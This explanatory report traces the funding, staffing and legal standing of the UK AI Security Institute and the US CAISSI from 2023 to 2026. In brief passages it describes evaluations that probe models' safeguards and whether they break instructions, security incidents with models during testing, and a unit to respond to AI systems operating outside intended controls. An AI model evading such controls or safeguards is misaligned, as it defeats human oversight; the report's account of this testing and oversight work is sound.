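# Budgets and staffing of government AI safety institutes, from rapid buildup to restructuring

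## What the institutes are and how they are funded

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests the most advanced AI models and reports the results to officials. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department. The American one, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. Both began in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". Neither can order a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release, so both test models by agreement with the developers.

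### Evaluations, and why governments wanted their own

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it is inclined to do, or what people can get it to do. To measure ability, testers might give a model hacking problems and count how many it solves. To study inclination, they give it a job and watch whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier. To test what people can get it to do, they try to get around the safeguards its developer built in. The AI Security Institute frames its research areas as similar questions, such as how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and how well current safeguards prevent misuse.

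In its cyber testing, for example, the institute gives models security tasks of different lengths, measured by roughly how long a human expert would need, and records how long a task each model can reliably finish. It repeats the tests as new models arrive. In September 2026, the British AI minister told the House of Commons that, on the institute's figures, this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that recent models were well ahead of the trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that pace, the length grows about twelvefold in eighteen months.

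Developers run tests like these themselves, but the UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that a state cannot act responsibly in such a new and fast-moving field without its own technical expertise. It made testing new models the institute's core job. Companies also have a commercial interest in how their own products are assessed. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims among ten gaps in the British system. It also pointed out that nothing guarantees action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's.

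Outside testers seem to find problems. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their newest models listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found. Nobody can say how many of them the companies would have caught unaided. The institute's independence is also limited, because it sees models before release only when the companies let it.

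### Names and dates

The two bodies have had seven names between them in under four years.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | The government launches the Foundation Model Taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | UK | The AI Safety Institute succeeds the Taskforce |
| November 2023 | US | The Biden administration announces the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside NIST |
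| 14 February 2025 | UK | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | US | CAISI becomes CAISSI, after the order of 29 September |

Published accounts disagree on some dates. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, gives the April and November 2023 dates for Britain and links the institute's founding to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It wrongly dates the British renaming to January 2025; the change was announced on 14 February, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates the US institute's creation to 2023, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI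 governance framework* puts it in late 2024, about a year too late.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the American institute into CAISI and kept it inside NIST. The institute's latest name is a by-product of an instruction to the whole executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's web notice, *Super Intelligence*, said the department was updating its communications as directed. NIST acted quickly; its topic page on the agency's AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on the afternoon after the signing.

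*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and applied to everything else only as far as the law allows. The new name does not indicate a new mission, and the center's published list of duties carried over from 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

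### Where the money comes from

In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets several years at a time in the Spending Review. The AI Security Institute's money comes out of its parent department's budget. Parliament still votes on the department's totals every year, but MPs do not vote separately on the institute's funding. Multi-year budgets help the institute recruit, because managers who know roughly how much money they will have in two years can offer jobs on that basis. In mid-2026, the institute advertised "long-term resourcing commitments" on its website, alongside a figure of £66 million a year. However, the settlement does not legally guarantee the institute a minimum budget. Ministers can move money within the department's budget, and a new government can reopen the whole settlement.

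An institute's parent department can also change. The AI Security Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from its founding. *Guardrails for growth* shows that by November 2026 MPs were scrutinising a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which appears to have taken over the science brief. When the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister at the end of that month, the footer of the institute's web page still placed them in DSIT (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Tracking the institute's money across that change requires both departments' accounts.

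American funding covers shorter periods, because Congress provides money one fiscal year at a time, starting each October, through laws called appropriations. When Congress misses the deadline and hasn't passed a temporary funding law, much of the government closes. The Commerce Department page with Lutnick's renaming statement later carried a banner notice that federal funding had returned and the offices were open.

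The US center's share comes as an earmark within NIST's budget, and the wording of the earmark matters. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Those two words set a ceiling and no floor. NIST could spend $6 million on the center, put the rest to other uses and still comply. (A loan from a separate government technology fund has added to the center's budget.)

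An authorization, unlike an appropriation, permits a programme and a level of spending but provides no money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill from June 2026, would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, puts the total at $120 million and notes that Congress would still need to appropriate the money each year.

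The authorized $20 million is not a considered estimate of what the center needs. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. Roll Call reported that he conceded nobody could yet say how much the center needs. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, included $100 million a year. Of the three figures in circulation by the end of June 2026, only the lowest, "up to" $10 million, was money Congress had provided.

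### Standing in law

No statute created either body. FedScoop reports that the American center lacks formal authorization from Congress, which legislators have been trying to provide. A Senate committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, and MeriTalk reports that four senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in February 2026. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the center into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, a tracker page from the American Institute of Physics, records that the bill was introduced on 18 June and passed committee unanimously a week later.

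The argument in Britain has been more about the institute's powers than about whether it should exist. When asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that Britain's existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That answer suits a hospital or bank that deploys an AI tool better than it suits AISI's work, which is testing models before anyone has deployed them. Sixteen months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI, and it listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the ten gaps it identified. According to the committee, AISI's work so far has relied on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent.

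A statute could make the body permanent, so that a minister could not rename, move or close it just by announcing the change. It could also give the body powers, by obliging companies to open their models to it or to act on what it finds. The British committee is asking for powers, while the American bill is mostly about permanence. The bill provides only for voluntary standards, and PolicyRisk notes that the section authorizing the center would lapse five years after enactment. Transformer expects that putting the center into law would insulate it somewhat from politics and help it recruit, but the same article describes the present difficulty as a lack of authority, since nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

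Because the institutes have no statutory basis, every name change in the table was an executive decision made without a legislative vote.

### The alignment community, and the evidence about it

The alignment community means the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company teams who work on making advanced AI systems act as intended. The AI Security Institute describes its own alignment research similarly, as studying how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to make them more reliable. The community is loosely defined and has no formal membership. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning models at OpenAI and then became head of AI safety at the US center, clearly belongs to it. Many people would also include Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, who ran a governance team at OpenAI, but some would not. A cyber specialist who joined from an intelligence agency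 would usually fall outside the community, even if they tested the same model as a colleague who belonged to it.

The community also produces a good deal of the commentary on the institutes. For example, Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large backer of AI safety work. Transformer's article on the US center quotes one of Coefficient Giving's managing directors second-hand and discloses the connection. The reporting is detailed and useful, but it comes from people who want the center to be bigger.

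The history of the two bodies after 2023 has to be pieced together from several kinds of record, each of which can be misread in a different way. Budget announcements are the easiest to find but the least reliable guide to spending. In the US, authorized money can be confused with appropriated money. Announcements can also combine cash with help in kind. AISI, for example, advertises its yearly funding alongside priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing capacity, which it cannot spend on salaries. Only accounts prepared after the end of the year show what a body spent.

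Staff counts mix different roles. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without a number. Including those teams makes the institute look larger than counting only researchers would, and neither figure shows how many researchers came from alignment work.

An institute's work may differ from its official mandate. After the UK renamed its institute, a minister told Parliament that AISI's team was concentrating on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In mid-2026 the institute's website still listed alignment and AI's influence on people's views among its research areas. Checking which description is more accurate requires looking at what the institute published.

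The people who left are the least documented. Few have said publicly why they left, and those who have may feel more strongly than those who quietly took another job.

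## Spending records in the United Kingdom, from £100 million to the 2026 Budget

British ministers have announced three large sums for the institute and its predecessor, the Taskforce: £100 million in April 2023, £240 million in June 2025 and £120 million in October 2026. Only the £240 million can be matched to the period it covers, and that requires combining two trade-press reports.

An announcement is a minister's public promise of money. An allocation puts the money in a department's budget for particular years. Outturn is what the department then spends. Nearly all the public figures for the institute are announcements or allocations.

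### The Taskforce's £100 million

Rishi Sunak's government announced the first funding, £100 million, on 24 April 2023 in a press release titled *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The money would start a Taskforce to help Britain build and adopt foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Taskforce would invest it in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted safe and reliable models, but also better public services and a competitive British industry. The government funded most computing power separately, having already promised around £900 million for a new supercomputer and a pool of computers for AI researchers.

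Ministers did not say how many years the £100 million would cover. They called it "initial" funding, and did so again in the UK government's announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

In its November 2023 founding paper for the institute, the UK government cited the same £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. The new institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy work. If the Taskforce spent money on all three, as the April plan implied, less than £100 million went on safety, and the figure is too high for the institute's first budget. The announcements don't show by how much.

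### The November 2023 commitment

In the founding paper, the government also promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". The money would come from the government's research and development budget, which was due to reach £20 billion the following year.

The promise was weaker than it sounds because the paper did not state the 2024–25 amount, so nobody could use the paper to check whether a later government had paid in full. The condition also left future ministers to judge whether the institute still needed the money, and the government did not offer to raise the amount with inflation.

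However, the wording offers a clue about the missing period, because funding for 2024–25 would mean the Taskforce's money ran into a second financial year. If the £100 million covered only 2023–24 and 2024–25, the average would be £50 million a year, and the government would have been promising roughly that much annually until 2030. This inference fails if the £100 million was meant to last longer or if the second year's share was much bigger than the first's.

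### The 2025 settlement

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the next sum in the June 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that DSIT received £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had published that January, and that £240 million of this money would go to the institute.

The "next three years" mentioned in the same article apply to a separate £1.2 billion for digital projects across government, not to the institute's funding. Highways Magazine, a roads industry trade title that covered the review, gives the period for the £2 billion as 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year over four years.

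Other evidence also supports the figure of £60 million a year. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, and the Treasury counts research and development as capital. The 2023 paper had placed the institute's money in the research budget. The £66 million a year that the institute advertised in mid-2026 is also much closer to £60 million than to £80 million.

The figures don't match exactly, because four years at £66 million would cost £264 million, £24 million more than the £240 million settlement. DSIT may have planned to spend more in some years than in others, or the £66 million may include money from elsewhere in the department. It may also be the budget for 2025–26, the year before the settlement began. In that case, the institute's average annual funding fell by about 9% in cash terms under the new settlement, while ministers were presenting the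 £240 million as an investment.

The institute's share was 12% of the £2 billion. The £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, about twice the institute's share for testing AI models.

### The increase of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the new chancellor, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money was to test new AI systems, conduct research and develop technical standards. *Budget 2026*, a City AM news report (Koopman, 2026), lists the £120 million in the Budget as part of a package worth more than £700 million.

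If "additional" means on top of the 2025 settlement, the £120 million raises the institute's total by half, from £240 million to £360 million. The effect on any single year is less clear, because the Treasury did not say when the institute would receive the money. The £120 million is presumably a total rather than an annual figure, since the Treasury did specify "per year" in the same announcement when it gave £10 million as the budget for a study of how AI will change jobs.

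| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Average yearly budget in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, 2027–28 and 2028–29 | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million |

The last column assumes the £240 million is spread evenly. The three-year reading seems most natural because the existing settlement ends in March 2030 and the first full financial year after the Budget begins in April 2027. But in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026 speech* (2026), Healey also mentioned a 2027 Spending Review, which could change the figures for the later years.

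Readers could easily mistake some of the other money in the package for the institute's funding. Healey announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This is close to the "loss of control" work that the government gave the institute in 2023, but Koopman reports the unit as a separate item. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but these are not cash and will support a new biosecurity laboratory rather than the institute.

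The Treasury justified security spending mainly in economic terms. It argued that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, businesses and public services could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and that managing those risks would reassure investors. Koopman reports that Healey also argued in his Budget speech that AI shows better than any other field why the state has to be involved.

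Events had also put ministers under pressure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to worries about cyber attacks and to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. A month before the Budget, the AI minister had given the Commons the institute's figures on how fast models' hacking abilities were growing. The rest of the package suggests that security was the main concern, since it included £60 million for AI-based cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of this proves that the incidents caused the increase.

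The increase also came when money was short. In the same speech, Healey said the government would spend £14 billion more on debt interest that year, according to the official forecast. £120 million is less than 1% of that extra interest, so ministers could still afford the increase.

### Comparison with 2023, after inflation

Whether the institute has more money than the Taskforce had depends on how many years the £100 million covered. On the rough assumption that prices rise by 3% a year, £100 million in 2023–24 has the same buying power as about £113 million in 2027–28.

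If the Taskforce's £100 million covered one year, an institute budget of £100 million in 2027–28 would be worth about 11% less in real terms. If it covered two years, the Taskforce had £50 million a year, or about £56 million in 2027–28 prices, and the institute's budget would be nearly 80% higher.

The two-year assumption fits the November 2023 paper better and makes the 2025 settlement look rather modest. At 3% inflation, the institute would need almost exactly £60 million in 2029–30 to match the £50 million of 2023–24. The Spending Review would therefore have roughly kept the institute at the Taskforce's level, and the real growth came in October 2026. At 4% inflation, £60 million would be about 5% short, so the settlement would be a small cut. Higher inflation is a real possibility, since Healey told MPs that oil and gas prices had pushed inflation up when it had been due to fall to its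 2% target early in 2026.

The comparison is still a little unfair to the institute, because the Taskforce's money also had to fund work on public services and British industry. A general measure of inflation is a poor guide to the prices of what the institute mainly buys, which is AI researchers' time and computing power.

### Computing power and the price of a good test

The institute's budget does not cover all of the computing it uses. In 2023 the UK government gave it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Civil Service World reports that the 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion that includes both the institute's £240 million and the money for a twentyfold expansion of that pool.

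National supercomputers are useful for the institute's own experiments and for testing models that anyone can download and run. They are less useful for testing the leading commercial models, which run on servers the developers control. To test those, the institute needs the developer to give or sell it access, and long tests require heavy use of the model.

In July 2026 the institute published a research briefing on how the size of a test budget affects the results. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the main argument, which is that anyone reading an estimate of a model's cyber risk should know how much computing the testers used to produce it. With low-budget tests, developers and policymakers may underestimate what a model can do and could then make poor decisions about its risks, its economic value and whether to release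 it. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

A model attempts a hacking task in steps. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Each step uses computing power, which costs money, so testers limit how long the model can work and how many times it can try. A model that fails may have been unable to do the task, or it may have reached one of these limits.

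Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success rises to 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. If testers pay for only one attempt and report a failure, a criminal who can afford fifty will find the model far more useful than the report suggested.

Real attempts are not independent in this way, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, however much testers spend. A larger budget therefore matters most for tasks just within a model's reach, and testers also learn the most about new risks from these tasks.

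The institute has an interest in concluding that good testing is expensive, since it does the testing and asks the Treasury for the money. But the basic point is hard to dispute, because letting a model continue after a failure can only add to the tasks it solves. The size of the effect, and whether a particular test is worth its price, are more open to question.

The briefing also makes a flat budget look less adequate. The length of the hacking tasks that models can finish has been doubling every five months, and longer tasks generally need more steps. Unless computing gets cheaper at a similar rate, £60 million will pay for fewer thorough tests each year, and the institute will have to test fewer models or accept less reliable results.

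### Payments to outside researchers

The AI Security Institute spends some of its money on people it does not employ. From the start, ministers expected it to work with private organisations that carry out research and evaluations. In November 2024 it launched a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. A bounty suits this work because the institute can pay outsiders for tests they devise without hiring them.

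Grants are a larger expense. The first big programme was for "systemic" AI safety, or research on protecting society as a whole from problems such as deepfakes and cyber attacks. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* reports that Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The institute began taking applications that October and offered up to £200,000 per project. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* limited applications to organisations based in Britain, which could bring in foreign partners, and scheduled the first awards for February 2025, about nine months after the announcement.

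The £5 million Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, three weeks after the institute was renamed. It was smaller than the systemic safety programme and had the same limit of £200,000 per project, but researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers asked for proposals on protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human oversight. They gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant. If every grant were for the maximum amount, the fund could pay for 25 projects and the systemic safety programme for 42.

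The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers for alignment work and is worth more than £15 million. The AI Security Institute gives the same figure on its website for its grants to research into solutions. If that figure excludes the two earlier programmes, the three together come to at least £28.5 million, a little under half of a £60 million annual budget. The payments are spread over several years, so grants probably take up a fairly small share of the budget in any one year.

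These grants matter to the alignment community out of proportion to their share of the budget, because researchers in other countries can take the institute's money without moving to London or joining the civil service. But a government that wants to save money can cancel the next round of grants more easily than it can dismiss staff.

### Outturn, and the move out of DSIT

None of these figures shows what the institute actually spent. Civil Service World describes it as a directorate, or division, of DSIT. Directorates don't publish separate accounts, so the institute's spending is included in the department's. Its actual spending could well differ from the plan, because new bodies often spend less than their allocation at first while they hire people and agree contracts, and the Taskforce was starting from nothing.

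Parliamentary questions can sometimes reveal spending figures, but one asked by a member of the House of Lords in March 2026 did not. It asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity, resources and partnerships, without specifically requesting a figure. In her reply, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the institute's agreements with its counterparts abroad.

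The accounts became harder to follow four months later, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026 and shared its work among other departments. Most of the science brief went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Responsibility for the institute would instead move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

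Members of the Lords worried that the reorganisation would disrupt the institute. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said any such reorganisation would take 12 months, which he compared to three generations of leading AI models. He asked for reassurance that the institute would not lose momentum. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new office at the centre of government. She also confirmed that the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, would continue, but gave no budget figure for the institute.

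The omission matters because the government promised in 2023 to fund the institute from the research and development budget, and in 2026 the institute and the main research funder went to different departments. Money normally follows a team when it changes departments, and the October increase suggests that the move did not hurt the institute financially. But the Treasury announced the £120 million without restating the £240 million or saying which department now held it. The first formal record of a transfer would normally be the Supplementary Estimates, the revised departmental budgets that the government puts to Parliament early in the calendar year.

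## Spending records in the United States, and how they compare

The US center's appropriation stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, even as the presidency and the center's name changed. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. In early December, Congress still had not passed a full-year budget, and the center was running on temporary funding.

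| Fiscal year | From Congress | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – |
| 2025 | $10 million | Part of a $10 million loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | The rest of the loan |
| 2027 | $27 million requested, no final decision | – |

### Three years at $10 million

The Biden administration announced the institute about a month into fiscal 2024. Congress did not finish that year's budget until March 2024, so NIST had to start the institute with existing funds. The institute's first dedicated funding was $10 million for fiscal 2024, and it received the same amount in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

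Congress funded 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly extends the previous year's budget, according to *FY26 Appropriations*, an article from the budget analysis service Federal Budget IQ. Legislators could therefore keep the institute at $10 million without debating the figure.

At 3% annual inflation, $10 million in fiscal 2026 buys what about $9.4 million bought in fiscal 2024. The rest of NIST did no better, with funding for its laboratories falling from $857.2 million to $843.9 million over the same period, according to a March 2026 budget presentation (NIST, 2026).

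The center may also have spent less than $10 million a year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* groups AI with quantum technology and biotechnology. In fiscal 2025 Congress appropriated $154.1 million for the three fields, and NIST committed $138.6 million, about 10% less. Unfilled jobs probably explain some of the difference, since the three fields had 385 positions but 319 full-time equivalents. An average across three fields is weak evidence about one small team, but it is a reason not to treat the appropriation as actual spending.

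### The Technology Modernization Fund loan

The center also got $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants a larger center, describes this money as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The think tank counts half of the loan in each year and puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million.

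The government approved the loan before it renamed the institute. The loan's purpose was narrower than the center's later duties. It was meant to help federal agencies adopt AI securely by funding evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, and the development of good practice. The Institute for Progress counts the loan in the center's budget because the work overlaps with those duties.

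NIST's submission shows a transfer of $4.3 million "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This is probably the first part of the loan, although NIST does not name the fund. If it is, the center had about $14.3 million available in fiscal 2025, and $5.7 million of the loan remained for the following year. The same table shows no such transfer in fiscal 2026. NIST may have left out money that had not yet arrived, but the absence of a transfer makes the $15 million less certain than the appropriation.

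If Congress appropriates $10 million for the center again in fiscal 2027 and nothing replaces the loan when it runs out, the center will have about a third less than the Institute for Progress's figure for fiscal 2026.

### Fiscal 2026 and the new name

Congress went back to writing a detailed budget for fiscal 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). In the explanatory statement that accompanied the law, Congress asked NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the center, so NIST's AI work as a whole had a guaranteed minimum but the center did not.

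The statement gave the center some indirect protection. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies could not cut a listed activity or move its money elsewhere without approval from the appropriations committees. NIST could probably still spend less than the maximum on the center.

The center's renaming in June 2025 did not change its funding, because it has no account of its own. Congress funds NIST through three accounts, for research, services to industry and construction, and the center's money is a small part of the research account. Only Congress could increase that amount, and it had already settled the fiscal 2025 budget before the renaming. Legislators used the new name in the fiscal 2026 statement but left the amount unchanged.

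The flat $10 million figure is poor evidence of what Congress thought of the new emphasis on security and standards. Legislators could have voted for it whether or not they liked the change, and most probably gave little thought to an item that made up about half of one percent of NIST's budget.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The White House proposed cutting NIST's budget from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million while enlarging the agency's AI center. About two-thirds of the cut would come from ending one-off projects that legislators had added to the budget. Excluding those projects, NIST's funding would still fall by 28%.

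AI was the only part of NIST for which the White House proposed a programme increase. NIST asked for $16.1 million more and 34 new positions for AI, while proposing to cut $29.5 million from quantum technology, $20.4 million from biotechnology and $52.9 million from basic measurement science. The Institute for Progress reports that the whole increase was for the center, raising its funding from $11 million to $27 million. The money would pay for rapid testing of the most advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad.

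NIST's own budget office later gave slightly different numbers. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 2026 presentation, showed the center growing by $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. Inflation probably explains the discrepancy. NIST's total for AI would rise by $17 million, including $16.053 million in new programme money and a $0.947 million adjustment for rising costs. Adding the adjustment to the center's $10 million gives about $11 million, and adding the programme money brings it to $27 million. The presentation's $28 million seems to come from adding the full $17 million to the adjusted $11 million, which would count the adjustment twice.

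The Institute for Progress points out that the White House prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Officials might have asked for more if they had seen those models.

### What Congress has done with the request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the budget on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Gates and Szakal put the bill's funding for NIST's laboratories at $725.4 million, slightly below the $729.2 million the White House requested. A total that low leaves room for the center's increase only if the House also accepts most of the cuts proposed for other fields.

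The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as one of several fields the money will support, but gives no separate figure for the center. The Senate total is well above the White House's $853.9 million and would make it easier to expand the center without cutting other research.

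Neither version is law. NIST is running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and stop them from starting new programmes, so the center cannot count on the new money when it makes job offers. If Congress extends the resolution for the whole year, as it did in 2025, the center may not get the money requested.

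The center has supporters in government, industry and advocacy groups. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported raising the center's authorization to $100 million. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee asking for an increase, but did not name a figure. The signatories included the Institute for Progress and two groups from the alignment community, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

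Most of the public enthusiasm in Congress has come from the House Science Committee, which authorizes programs. Appropriators decide how much money those programs get, and they also have to fund the FBI, NASA and the census from the same bill.

The administration could find some money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress suggests shifting funds within NIST's research account, about 70% of which it considers flexible, or drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Shifting funds looks harder than the think tank implies, because the fiscal 2026 statement capped the center at $10 million and restricted moves between listed activities. Other agencies could also lend the center staff or pay it to run evaluations, but the Institute for Progress describes such support as piecemeal and not enough for even a small center.

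### Why the bills to establish the center bring no cash

Three proposals from 2026 would write the center into law.

| Proposal | Money it would authorize | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | Discussion draft, June |
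| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | No sum in the section on the center | Introduced in the Senate in February |

If H.R. 9363 passed, the center would still depend on annual appropriations, because authorizations provide no money. The bill might help indirectly, since appropriators find it easier to fund a body that Congress has formally established. However, the bill's $20 million is less than the White House has already requested.

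The bills will lapse unless they pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. When the Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, still hoped to settle the amount before the bill reached the House floor. In July he told Kratsios that the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

Obernolte's larger proposal is the June discussion draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes $100 million a year for three years, which would pay for overseeing new transparency rules for AI developers and licensing the private auditors who check that developers comply, as well as for testing models. The center's legal basis would expire three years after the law took effect.

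Authorizations normally provide no money, but the draft would let the center charge fees to the auditors and to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. It could spend the money "without further appropriation", up to the cost of its work, so this income would not depend on the annual budget. The center would first have to set the fees through the formal process for making federal regulations, which often takes a year or more, leaving perhaps two years of income before the law expired. AI companies would also be paying for the body that tests them, though American drug companies already pay fees towards the review of new medicines.

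The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, is the least ambitious on funding. Its section on the center lists the center's functions and rules out new enforcement powers, but authorizes no money for those functions.

### What the money would buy

Nobody in Congress has published an estimate of what the center needs. The most detailed public estimate is the Institute for Progress's 2026 cost model, which starts from the duties that the Trump administration gave the center in its AI Action Plan and in the 2025 statement renaming the center. To estimate how many people each duty would take, the Institute for Progress spoke to evaluation organisations and looked at staffing at bodies such as the British institute.

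The cost estimates cover two versions of the center. A "limited" center, at $26 million a year, could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. An "equipped" center, at $84 million a year, could do everything on the list, including testing more often, studying foreign AI projects with the intelligence agencies and leading work on international standards. The White House's $27 million request would pay for roughly the limited version.

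The model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Multiplying by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs gives about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for further overhead, followed by 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

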